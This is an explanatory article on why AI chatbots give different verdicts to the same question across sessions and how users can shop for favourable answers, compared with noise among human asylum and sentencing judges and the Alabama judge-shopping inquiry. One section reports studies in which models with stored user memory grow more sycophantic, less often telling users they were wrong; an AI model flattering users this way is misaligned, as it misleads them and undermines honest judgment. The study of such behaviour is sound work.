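# Inconsistent AI Verdicts Across Sessions and Shopping for Favourable Answers

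## Why the same question can get different verdicts

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write an answer one small piece of text at a time. They usually choose each piece partly by chance, so a person who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. This hardly matters for a recipe, but it matters more when the question has sides, such as who should win a lawsuit, who was at fault in a quarrel, or whether an essay broke the rules. The bottom-line answer to such a question is a verdict, and a change of verdict between two askings is a flip. Flips make answer shopping possible, which means asking repeatedly and then using only the verdict one likes. Litigants have long done something similar by trying to pick a friendly judge.

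Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put the same legal question, in identical wording, 20 times to each of three leading models of the time. Each time was a new session, a conversation that starts with no record of earlier ones. The question came from a real 1994 appeal, with the names changed. A Colorado law had closed certain criminal records to anyone who wanted them for direct advertising. Two law partners and the director of a recovery programme had relied on those records to write to people facing traffic and alcohol charges, and they sued, claiming that the law violated their constitutional rights. The models had to decide whether they or the state should win.

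GPT-4o picked one side 12 times and the other 8 times. Claude 3.5 split 11 to 9, and Gemini 1.5 split 10 to 10. Stability, the share of answers that match the most common one, was therefore 60, 55 and 50 percent. The lowest possible score for a question with two answers is 50. This is an extreme case, which the researchers chose from a set of 500 because all three models gave inconsistent answers to it. The question is also contested, meaning that informed people disagree and no answer key exists, and the appeal judges had split two to one. The verdict depended heavily on whether the law restricted speech more than necessary, and the models' answers on that point varied between runs.

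### How chance enters an answer

A model's basic unit is the token, a word or part of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, work through the choice of a single token with small numbers. Their imaginary customer-service model has four options for what comes next: look up the order, pass the case to a human, ask for details, or deny the request. From the text so far, the model computes a score for each option: 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

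probability of option i = exp(score i / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score j / T) over all options j

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the four exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. They add up to 19.13, so the first option has a probability of 12.18 ÷ 19.13, or 64 percent. At other temperatures, the same scores give different probabilities.

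| Temperature | Look up the order | Pass to a human | Ask for details | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that range contains it. It adds that token to the text, and the model scores every candidate again for the next position. This repeats until the answer ends. Once two runs differ by a single token, the model computes all later scores from different text. An answer that reasons for several paragraphs before its verdict involves hundreds of these draws, and an early sentence in favour of one party can make a conclusion for that party more likely.

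Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Not every model allows this. OpenAI's o1, which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tried, runs at a fixed temperature of 1.

### Why answers differ even at temperature zero

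The split verdicts in the Colorado case came at temperature zero. There was no deliberate draw, yet the models still changed sides.

Part of the explanation is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it returns 0 because the 0.1 was rounded away. If it does the subtraction before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A language model performs enormous numbers of additions for every token.

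Rounding would give the same result each time if the additions always ran in the same order. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab trace the varying order to how servers group requests. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The batch's size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, although the contents of their requests do not affect it.

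Horace He and colleagues sent one open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of that software took 42 seconds for work that normally takes 26, which helps explain why a commercial service might not use it.

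A rounding difference is tiny, so it can change the chosen token only when the top two scores nearly tie. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, where a last-digit change switches the choice from "eggs" to "butter". Changes in hardware and software can also trigger different outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy decoding gave different outputs across twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, but almost no variation when the calculations carried more digits. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Verma swapped a single software component, and the text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

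Most of this evidence concerns wording, and differently worded answers can still agree, as when one says Queens and another says New York City. But a contested question probably produces more near-ties at the points that decide the verdict, where temperature zero would help least. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that people who use one AI model to grade another's work commonly assume that greedy decoding makes the grade repeatable. Nobody outside the companies can confirm why the three commercial models in the Colorado test varied, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme offer rounding, varied hardware and server load only as possible causes. In its guidance for developers, OpenAI promises only "mostly deterministic" outputs, even to those who fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws.

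Companies also replace or adjust models without telling anyone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints (the addresses through which other software reaches a hosted model) and tracked the probabilities returned. Over more than four months they flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The companies they asked about earlier changes either did not reply or would not give details. The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about one every fourteen months, so a silent update will seldom explain two opposite verdicts on the same afternoon, but it is a plausible explanation when the verdicts are months apart.

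### Four sources of change

The European Patent Office's notice *Why don’t I get the same answer to the same prompt* is for users of its Legal Interactive Platform, which answers legal questions with a language model. The office explains that such models use statistical methods instead of fixed rules, so their responses are "not entirely predictable". That is a fair account of resampling, which means asking the same model the identical question again in a new session. Three other things can also change a verdict, and people who compare answers often mix them up.

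The verdict can change when the same question is asked in different words, from another point of view or in another format. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models agreed more readily with a belief when the user stated it in the first person than when it belonged to a third party. Someone who describes a quarrel as their own may therefore get a more favourable verdict, and asking again in the same words will not remove that bias.

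A user can also switch to another model, knowingly or not. In the legal test, pairs of models agreed only 70 to 79 percent of the time. A switch can go unnoticed because the model's name may not change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI companies and found that the name "deepseek-chat" had stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Seven of the companies offered both a chatbot and a service for developers, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running. The same model can also behave differently depending on which company sells it. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, adds a content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks. A company can also rewrite a model's standing instructions without renaming it, as OpenAI did in January 2026 to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

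Memory and user settings are the remaining source of different verdicts. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot may draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. With these features on, a new chat is not strictly a new session, because it starts with a record of the user. An "Unpersonalized" temporary chat comes closer to being one.

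Jain and colleagues tested how such a record affects a model's verdicts. They collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students and condensed each student's history into a memory profile. Then they gave several models ten everyday conflicts from an online forum, each ending in some version of "Was I wrong?" Forum members had ruled against the person asking in all ten. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any wrongdoing in 30 percent of its answers. With a profile, that share rose by 45 percentage points. The rise was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because another AI model sorted the answers, and it matched the majority of human raters only about 82 percent of the time. But sorting errors probably don't explain a 45-point rise.

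*PersistBench* (2026) uses the term memory-induced sycophancy for cases where stored beliefs sway an answer that ought to be neutral. This kind of memory adds noise, the unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same, and can also bias verdicts by pushing them repeatedly toward the user.

### The arithmetic of asking again

How much does a person gain by resampling? Call the chance of a favourable verdict on one try p. The chance of an unfavourable one is then 1 − p, and the chance of n unfavourable verdicts in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. In every other case at least one verdict is favourable, so the chance of success is

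1 − (1 − p)^n

If a verdict has a 30 percent chance of appearing on each try, the chance of getting it at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent. In the Colorado case, GPT-4o gave its less common verdict in 8 of 20 runs. If 40 percent is the true rate, a person who wanted that verdict would have a 78 percent chance of getting it within three tries.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent. New sessions with memory switched off should be nearly independent when the model samples its tokens at random. At temperature zero, requests sent a few seconds apart may run under the same server load and return the same answer, so five tries would count as fewer than five independent ones.

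A more common mistake is to put an average into the formula. Suppose a study covers 100 questions. The model never gives the favourable verdict on 90 of them and gives it half the time on the other 10, so the average is 5 percent. With that average, the formula gives a 40 percent chance of at least one favourable verdict in ten tries (1 − 0.95^10). The true figure is about 10 percent, because the 90 questions never produce a favourable verdict, while almost all of the other 10 produce at least one (1 − 0.5^10 is 99.9 percent). The 40 percent figure would be right if every question had a 5 percent chance. When the chances are uneven, using the average always gives too high a figure, because each extra try adds less than the one before.

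The same arithmetic applies when programmers let a model attempt a coding problem many times. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares a set of three problems with success chances of 0.1, 70 and 90 percent to a set with chances of 5, 10 and 25 percent. On a single try, the first set averages 53 percent and the second 13. Over twenty tries, the calculated chance of at least one success averages 67 percent for the first set and 84 for the second, because the first set's hardest problem is still very unlikely to be solved.

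Resampling therefore helps only with unstable questions, and a shopper can usually find out quickly which those are. If the favourable verdict comes up half the time, ten failures in a row happen about one time in a thousand. Rare verdicts are harder to rule out. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a run of attempts with no successes does not prove that the chance is zero. A verdict with a true chance of 5 percent will fail to appear in 20 tries about 36 percent of the time, so a question that gets the same verdict all 20 times may still occasionally get a different one. Where the chance is close to zero, the shopper has to change that chance by rephrasing the question, switching models or letting memory influence the answer.

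### Private use and showing the answer to others

A user who asks the same question five times in private and believes the one answer he likes misleads only himself, even though he has seen the other four. If he had counted the answers, as in a majority vote, he would have seen from the split that the question was close.

When a user sends the chosen verdict to someone else, such as an opponent, an employer or a court, the recipient sees one answer and can't tell how many others were discarded. Reading it closely may not help. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposite answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found no unsound analysis in any of them, only different weights on the same arguments. A link to the original conversation is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI leaves the list of memory sources out of shared chats.

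The formula also shows how much information the recipient loses. If the model sides with the sender 70 percent of the time in a strong case and 30 percent of the time in a weak one, a favourable verdict from a single asking is 2.3 times as likely in the strong case, so it carries some information. If the sender asks up to five times and shows only a favourable verdict, they will get one to show in 99.8 percent of strong cases and 83 percent of weak ones. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the recipient learns almost nothing from the verdict about which kind of case it is.

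## Asylum decisions that depend on the judge

Human judges also reach opposite verdicts in similar cases, and American asylum decisions provide some of the best evidence of how often they do. The United States grants asylum to people who have a well-founded fear of persecution at home because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or social group. An official must decide whether the applicant's story is true and whether it meets that test. An applicant who is wrongly refused asylum may face prison, torture or death after deportation.

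*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared decisions at four levels of this system. The data covered about 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, who interview applicants first, and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, who give most unsuccessful applicants a fresh hearing. The data also included 126,000 decisions by an appeals board and 4,215 by federal appeal courts. The judges' decisions, which are the most useful here, date from January 2000 to August 2004.

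### Why judges of one court can be compared

A judge with a low grant rate may have had weaker cases. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at applicants from fifteen countries, including China, Colombia and Ethiopia. Each country had at least 500 claims in a year and a national grant rate of at least 30 percent, so officials broadly agreed that many of these applicants were genuine refugees. The researchers also left out detained applicants as far as they could. They then compared judges within the same court, and their closest comparison covered only applicants of one nationality.

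Comparing judges within the same court matters because its administrators assign cases to even out the workload, without regard to merit. Over many cases, each judge should receive about the same mix of strong and weak claims. Chance still causes some differences, but they are limited. Suppose a court grants 30 percent of claims and one judge hears 50 claims, the minimum for the single-country comparisons. If that judge applied the same standard as everyone else, their grant rate would fall between about 17 and 43 percent nineteen times in twenty.

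Comparisons between cities are less reliable because people with different histories may settle in different places. Chinese applicants won 7 percent of their cases in Atlanta and 76 percent in Orlando. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues knew of no reason why Orlando would attract so many more genuine refugees, but they could not rule out that it did.

### The spread within one court

The four largest courts all had judges at both extremes.

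| Court and applicants | Court average | Lowest judge | Highest judge | Share of judges far from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 30% | 5% | 88% | 50% |
| New York, Albanians | 67% | 5% | 96% | 14% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 36% | 9% | 81% | 45% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 52% | 3% | 84% | 28% |

"Far" means that the judge's grant rate differed from the court's average by more than half of that average. In Los Angeles, that is a grant rate under 18 or over 54 percent. The measure understates the spread in New York, where no judge can count as far above average because that would require granting more than 100 percent of claims. The two New York judges who granted 5 and 96 percent of claims worked in the same suite of offices.

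Luck in the assignment of cases can't produce gaps of this size. But some offices were much more consistent than others. Two of the eight regional asylum offices had similar average grant rates, 35 and 38 percent, but 6 percent of officers in the first were far from the average, compared with 35 percent in the second. Supervisors reviewed every decision in both offices, so review does not guarantee that officers will decide alike. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues think that training, review and quality checks may explain why some offices were more consistent, but they did not test this.

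They also warn against assuming that an unusual judge is wrong. A judge who grants far more claims than average may be deciding them correctly while harsher colleagues pull the average down.

### Lawyers, gender and earlier careers

For 66,443 of the cases, the researchers compared grant rates with facts about the applicants and with the judges' published biographies. Having a lawyer made the biggest difference. Applicants with a lawyer won 45.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.3 percent for those without. Lawyers may turn down weak cases, which would exaggerate their effect, but they also find supporting evidence and expert witnesses, and the researchers doubt that selection explains the whole gap. Clients of Georgetown University's student law clinic won 89 percent of their cases. Two of the researchers helped choose those clients and report that they required only a genuine, non-frivolous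 claim, though even this requirement involves some selection.

Women judges granted 53.8 percent of claims and men 37.3 percent. Different careers might explain some of this gap, because 29 percent of the women and only 9 percent of the men had worked for non-governmental organisations that defended immigrants or poor people. Grant rates were also lower among judges who had worked longer for the immigration enforcement agencies, at 48.2 percent for those who had never worked there, 42.9 percent after one to five years, 40.2 after six to ten, and 31.3 after eleven or more. But the gender gap remained among judges with similar careers. Among those with no enforcement experience, women granted 59.4 percent of claims and men 39.6.

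Taylor (2008), in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, accepts the evidence of disparity but calls the findings on gender and ideology preliminary. Women judges are on average more liberal than men, so the usual statistical methods may fail to separate the effects of gender and ideology. The gender comparison also combines judges from different courts, so random assignment doesn't ensure that the men and women heard similar cases. Among asylum officers, the gap was small and in the opposite direction, with men granting 44 percent of cases and women 41 percent.

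### Newer figures

The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a nonprofit research group, obtains the immigration courts' records and publishes each judge's asylum grant rates. Its *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that individual judges' rates for the six years to August 2025 ranged from 4.8 to 97.1 percent in San Francisco and from 2.6 to 92.4 percent in New York. These ranges are about as wide as those in the older study.

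Not all of that spread comes from the judges' attitudes. The national grant rate halved in the last of the six years, from 38.2 to 19.2 percent, so a judge's rate depends partly on when they heard most of their cases. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) reports that some judges now handle specialised groups of cases, which weakens the assumption that cases are assigned at random. A court's range also depends only on its two most extreme judges, and a bigger court is more likely to have extreme ones. But size doesn't fully explain the differences in range between courts. El Paso and Tucson each had five judges with enough cases to compare, and their denial rates spanned 66 percentage points in El Paso and 16 in Tucson.

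Disparities can shrink when a court works on them. TRAC describes an earlier effort, which the Attorney General at the time encouraged, that seemed to narrow the differences while it lasted.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The asylum figures show that judges differ. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) separate three of the ways judges can differ, in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* and at greater length in their book *Noise*.

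Some judges are harsher on average than others, and this difference is called level noise. The spread among Miami judges is level noise, at least for Colombian cases, because random assignment gave them similar applicants.

Pattern noise arises when judges react differently to particular cases and so would rank the same files in different orders. Two judges who each grant 40 percent of claims may grant them to different people, and this disagreement would not show up in their averages. Pattern noise seems to have occurred at one of the regional asylum offices. Across all the selected countries, only about one officer in eleven was far from the office's average, but on Indian applicants alone, 15 of 39 were. Grant rates for Indian applicants ran from 3 to 88 percent.

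Occasion noise is variation within one judge, who may decide the same case differently on another day. Researchers cannot detect it in the asylum data because judges do not normally decide the same case twice without remembering the first time.

All three have counterparts in AI:

- Level noise appears when one model sides with tenants, plaintiffs or students more often than another model does. A user can exploit it by switching models.
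- Pattern noise appears when two models favour each side equally often but disagree about which cases deserve it. Switching models can exploit this too, although the user can't tell in advance which model will help.
- Occasion noise appears when one model changes its verdict on an identical question in a new session. Resampling exploits it.

Rephrasing is harder to classify. When people happen to word the same question differently and get different verdicts, the effect resembles occasion noise because the cause is an irrelevant circumstance, but a wording that regularly helps the same side introduces bias.

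Occasion noise is much easier to measure in a model than in a person, because a model can answer the same question again with no memory of its earlier answer. The split verdicts that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme got from a single model were pure occasion noise, while the disagreement between their models probably mixes all three types of noise.

An asylum seeker in Miami would gain a lot by choosing the judge. Random assignment exists partly to prevent that, but a chatbot user can choose freely among models.

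### The error formula

Noise and bias contribute to error in the same way. The formula, which appears in slides on the noise framework from the National Academies, is

error = bias² + noise²

Error here means the average of the squared mistakes. Bias is the average mistake, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, which measures how widely they scatter around their average.

Suppose the right sentence for a crime is 5 years, and three judges give 4, 6 and 8. Their average is 6, so the bias is 1 year. The sentences differ from that average by −2, 0 and 2 years. The squares of those differences average 2.67, which is the noise squared. Adding the squared bias, as in the formula, gives an error of 1 + 2.67 = 3.67. The judges' mistakes, measured from the right sentence, are −1, 1 and 3 years, and their squares (1, 1 and 9) also average 3.67.

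The formula works because each mistake is the shared bias plus that judge's own deviation from the average. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which disappears in the average because the deviations add up to zero. The slides compare estimates that have a bias of 3.16 and no noise with estimates that have no bias and noise of 3.16. Both sets have a mean squared error of about 10. Eliminating noise therefore helps even if the bias stays. Noise in opposite directions does not cancel out, so wrongly deporting one person doesn't make up for wrongly granting asylum to another.

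Squaring also treats mistakes in either direction as equally bad, which not everyone would accept in asylum cases. Calculating bias requires a right answer, and a contested question has none to check against. Noise can still be measured, because it depends only on how far the verdicts differ from one another. If one side counts as 1 and the other as 0, noise squared is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of verdicts for the first side. GPT-4o's 12–8 split in the Colorado case gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25.

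### Many judges, one file

Experiments can rule out differences between cases by giving every judge the same file. William Austin and Thomas Williams did this in a 1977 survey of 47 judges. According to a review of *Noise* on the economics site Econlib, the judges' recommended sentences for one burglary ranged from 30 days in jail with a $100 fine to five years in prison.

In a larger experiment, published in 1981, Kevin Clancy and colleagues asked 208 federal judges to sentence the defendants in the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges agreed unanimously on a prison term in only 3 of the 16. The average sentence was 7 years, and two judges chosen at random would differ by almost 4 years on the same case.

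Because every judge saw every case, this design can separate level noise from pattern noise. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein put each at about 2.4 years. The squares add up as in the error formula, so total noise is √(2.4² + 2.4²), or about 3.4 years. About half of the squared noise was pattern noise, which a comparison of judges' averages, like the one in the asylum study, would miss. Some of the pattern noise may have been occasion noise, since each judge sentenced each defendant only once.

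Differences in the strength of the cases can't explain any of the spread here. But written files leave out witnesses and lawyers' arguments, so the spread in a real courtroom could be larger or smaller.

### Do hungry judges rule more harshly?

The best-known claim about occasion noise concerns Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges who took two food breaks a day. The share of rulings that favoured the prisoner fell from about 65 percent at the start of each session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65 percent after a break. The researchers suggested that a run of decisions tires judges, who then take the easy option of refusing, and that a meal or a rest restores them.

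The comparison is fair only if the order of the cases is unrelated to their strength. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard asked people involved in the hearings and learned that the order was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

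Andreas Glöckner raised another objection in 2016. Favourable rulings took about 7 minutes and refusals about 5, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to end the session with short ones, mostly refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce much of the decline even if hunger had no effect.

A fall from 65 percent to almost zero is not a believable measure of hunger's effect, though the critics have not shown that hunger has no effect. Kahneman and colleagues claim more cautiously that mood, fatigue and weather have "modest but detectable effects" on sentences. If so, decisions probably vary much more between people than within one person's own record. A single language model can vary widely, as in the Colorado case, where one model's answers split almost evenly.

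### What greater consistency costs

The most ambitious American attempt to make judges agree was the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which took effect in 1987. A judge looked up the seriousness of the offence on one side of a grid and the defendant's criminal record on the other, and normally had to choose a sentence within the range of months shown. The tax-law blog Federal Tax Crimes (2021) describes federal sentencing before the guidelines as "much a crap shoot".

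Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated in 1999 that the expected gap between two judges' average sentences was about 17 percent, or five months, just before the Guidelines, and then fell to about 11 percent, or four months, a real but modest improvement. By comparison, the more generous of the two New York asylum judges was nineteen times as likely as the other to grant an Albanian's claim.

The Guidelines left judges little room to consider a defendant's upbringing or family. They also gave prosecutors more power, because the choice of charge largely determined the sentencing range. Some of the old variation may therefore have moved to prosecutors' charging decisions, where it is harder to see. A shared rule can also spread a mistake, which reduces noise but adds bias in the error formula. The Guidelines adopted a ratio from federal drug law that treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams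 of powder. Judges across the country then gave much longer sentences for crack, and most of the defendants were Black. The Supreme Court made the Guidelines advisory in 2005, and Crystal Yang later found that differences between judges had roughly doubled.

In *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, a response to the asylum study, Legomsky asks whether substantial consistency is possible "at a price that is worth paying". According to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008), he concludes that people must sometimes accept unequal justice because the alternatives are worse. He feared that politicians would react to the study's figures by firing judges with unusual grant rates, which would damage the independence of the remaining judges.

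Legomsky also argued, as Taylor explains, that asylum law leaves judges an exceptionally wide range of reasonable choices. The danger applicants face varies by degree, but the verdict has to be yes or no. Two careful judges who draw the line in slightly different places will therefore give opposite answers to every applicant who falls between the two lines.

Taylor's own evidence comes from disability benefits. In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration singled out judges who approved more than 70 percent of claims and put all their decisions through extra screening. The judges' association sued, arguing that the extra screening pressured judges to refuse claims. The agency dropped the targeting before the court ruled in 1984. The court let the rest of the programme continue but found that the focus on approval rates had violated the spirit of the law on judges' independence.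 About ten years later, a federal advisory body proposed regular performance reviews for these judges. Some judges opposed the proposal, which contributed to Congress ending the body's funding in 1995.

Independence doesn't make judges consistent either. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues wanted to move the immigration courts out of the Justice Department, but Taylor answers that this would remove the usual tools for making decisions more uniform. Krent and Morris found that the federal judges and magistrates who review disability rulings show the same kind of inconsistency as the agency's own judges. Taylor suggests an independent agency with internal performance reviews.

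This defence covers differences between judges who hold different considered views, and one could defend a variety of AI models on similar grounds. It is a much weaker defence of occasion noise, because no one loses independence when a judge gives the same answer before and after lunch, or when a model gives the same answer in two sessions.

Legomsky's fear about firings has since come true. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned during the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, 38 percent of those employed before. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that President Trump removed judges with high grant rates. Of 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. In June 2026, the courts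 denied 94 percent of claims. Judges have less room to disagree when they grant so few claims, so the noise has probably fallen, but the total error has still risen if many of the refused applicants were genuine refugees.

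## The Alabama judge-shopping case

When judges differ as widely as they do in the asylum courts, a litigant gains a lot by choosing among them. Judge-shopping means steering a case towards a judge who seems favourable, or away from one who does not. Lawyers discuss their motives in private, so outsiders seldom learn them. One exception is In re Vague, an inquiry named after one of the lawyers involved, in which three federal judges investigated why two legal teams had dropped their lawsuits on the same evening.

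Both suits challenged an April 2022 Alabama law that made it a felony to give a minor puberty blockers, hormones or certain operations to affirm a gender that differs from the minor's sex. Whether the lawyers could choose their judge is a separate question from whether the law was constitutional.

### Three lawsuits in eleven days

Judge Liles Burke's *Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, reconstructs the events almost hour by hour. Two legal teams had begun preparing separate challenges before the law passed. The first included the National Center for Lesbian Rights and the Birmingham law firm Lightfoot, Franklin & White. It filed Ladinsky v. Ivey in Alabama's Northern District on April 8, a few hours after the governor signed the law. The second, which included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), filed Walker v. Marshall in the Middle District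 three days later.

| Date in April 2022 | Suit | Judge | How the judge got the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Ladinsky | Manasco | Random draw; she withdrew the same day |
| 11 | Ladinsky | Cornelius | Random draw; a magistrate judge, whom not all parties accepted |
| 12 | Walker | Marks | Random draw |
| 14 | Ladinsky | Axon | Random draw |
| 15 | Walker | Burke | Random draw, after a transfer to the Northern District |
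| 15 | Ladinsky | Burke | Transfer by Judge Axon |
| 19 | Eknes-Tucker | Huffaker | Random draw |
| 20 | Eknes-Tucker | Burke | Reassignment, because he had presided over the related cases |

The Walker team wanted Judge Myron Thompson, who had ruled for transgender plaintiffs in a dispute over driving licences. They marked their suit as related to that case, and Carl Charles, a lawyer on the team, called Thompson's chambers to say an urgent request was coming. The case was randomly assigned to Chief Judge Emily Marks instead. To avoid conflicting rulings, she sent it to the Northern District, where Ladinsky was already pending.

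The Ladinsky team was happy with Judge Annemarie Axon. Melody Eagan, one of its lead lawyers, thought that Axon, as a mother of school-age children, might sympathise with parents who wanted to make their children's medical decisions. Eagan put Burke near the bottom of her list because he had held elected office and she thought he was probably a social conservative. A colleague took her to mean that their chances before him were "slim to none".

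At 4:41 on the afternoon of Friday, April 15, Axon transferred Ladinsky to Burke, who had received Walker earlier that day. The Walker team dismissed its suit at 6:24 and the Ladinsky team followed at 6:33. They had agreed on that order because Eagan wanted a guarantee that the Walker lawyers would not change their minds and continue alone. The ACLU then gave up its challenge. The Ladinsky team spent the Easter weekend preparing a new suit with new plaintiffs, Eknes-Tucker v. Ivey, which it filed in the Middle District on Tuesday and which was before Burke by Wednesday.

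On May 13, Burke ruled for the plaintiffs and blocked the ban on puberty blockers and hormones until trial, which was everything they were still asking for. The lawyers had lost several days of a very tight schedule trying to avoid a judge who then agreed with them. Judge-shoppers have to guess how a judge will rule from little more than reputation, whereas a chatbot user who asks again has already read the verdict he is rejecting.

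### The inquiry and the sanctions

Eagan had told a news site over the weekend that her team planned to refile. Burke saw the report, wrote that the dismissals could give the appearance of judge-shopping, and sent his order to the chief judges of Alabama's three federal districts. They appointed a panel with one judge from each district. The panel held five hearings, took sworn testimony from all 39 lawyers involved and forbade them to discuss their testimony with one another. In *Final Report of Inquiry*, Proctor, Watkins and Beaverstock (2023) concluded that certain lawyers had "purposefully attempted to circumvent the random case assignment procedures" and found misconduct by eleven lawyers.

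The panel left punishment to Burke, who reviewed the evidence anew and held more hearings. In February 2025 he sanctioned three of the eleven. He publicly reprimanded Eagan and her law partner Jeffrey Doss, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

The third, Charles, was punished for misleading the panel. He had testified four times that he had not called any judge's chambers, and corrected himself only after a panel member read out his phone number. Charles said he had been nervous and had forgotten the call. Burke found he had lied, fined him $5,000 and referred him to federal prosecutors, who charged him with making a false statement. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Indicted for False Statement in Judge Shopping Probe* (2025) reports that he pleaded not guilty. A judge dismissed the charge in June 2026 for reasons that remain sealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge-Shopping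 Indictment in Alabama Dropped in Sealed Order* (2026).

### The lawyers' defence

Eagan and Doss relied mainly on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a plaintiff drop a suit by filing a notice, without permission from the judge or the opponent. The plaintiff must file the notice before the opponent serves an answer or asks for judgment without a trial, and Alabama had done neither. After a first dismissal of this kind, the plaintiff can normally sue again. Eagan argued that no reason for dismissing a suit this way could be improper, because the rule does not require a reason.

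Several legal scholars have supported the sanctioned lawyers. *Law Profs Urge 11th Circ. To Toss Judge-Shopping Sanctions* (Arnold, 2025) reports that seven law professors told the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, that federal law does not forbid judge-shopping. The professors also feared that the sanctions would discourage lawyers from taking such cases, especially those who work unpaid. Experts quoted in Law360's *Experts Warn Of 'Slippery Slope' In Judge Shopping Sanctions* called the punishment unusually harsh.

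Eagan and Doss also denied evading a random draw, because Ladinsky had not been randomly assigned to Burke. They believed that under local practice, related cases go to the judge with the earlier suit, who was Axon. Axon's order transferring the case gave only "efficiency and judicial economy" as the reason. She was in the middle of a long criminal trial, but Proctor and colleagues record that none of the lawyers knew this until the panel told them a month later. Some of them suspected that Burke had sought a politically sensitive case, but their counsel later conceded that this was wrong. Eagan testified that she filed in another district to get a randomly chosen judge.

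That explanation is hard to accept given their colleagues' testimony and some of their own. One member of the team admitted that if Burke had transferred the case to Axon, they would have treated it as a "bank error" in their favour. Doss conceded that he probably would not have dismissed the suit if it had gone to Thompson. Both answers suggest that the team objected more to Burke himself than to how he got the case.

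Other parts of Burke's reasoning are weaker. He argued that lawyers who believed they had an absolute right to dismiss would not have bothered to find new plaintiffs. But a cautious lawyer might believe she had that right and still want to avoid an accusation, which is roughly what Eagan said she was doing. Burke also relied on the witnesses' fidgeting and lack of eye contact, and he was judging people who had tried to avoid him.

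The lawyers also objected to the procedure, saying the panel had given them too little notice of what it was investigating and had arranged for junior lawyers to be questioned without counsel present. The panel answered that its first order had described the conduct in question and that every lawyer had a chance to respond. Law Dork's *Alabama federal judges forced LGBTQ advocates into a long, secretive "inquiry"* calls the investigation unprecedented.

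### Does the reason for dismissing matter?

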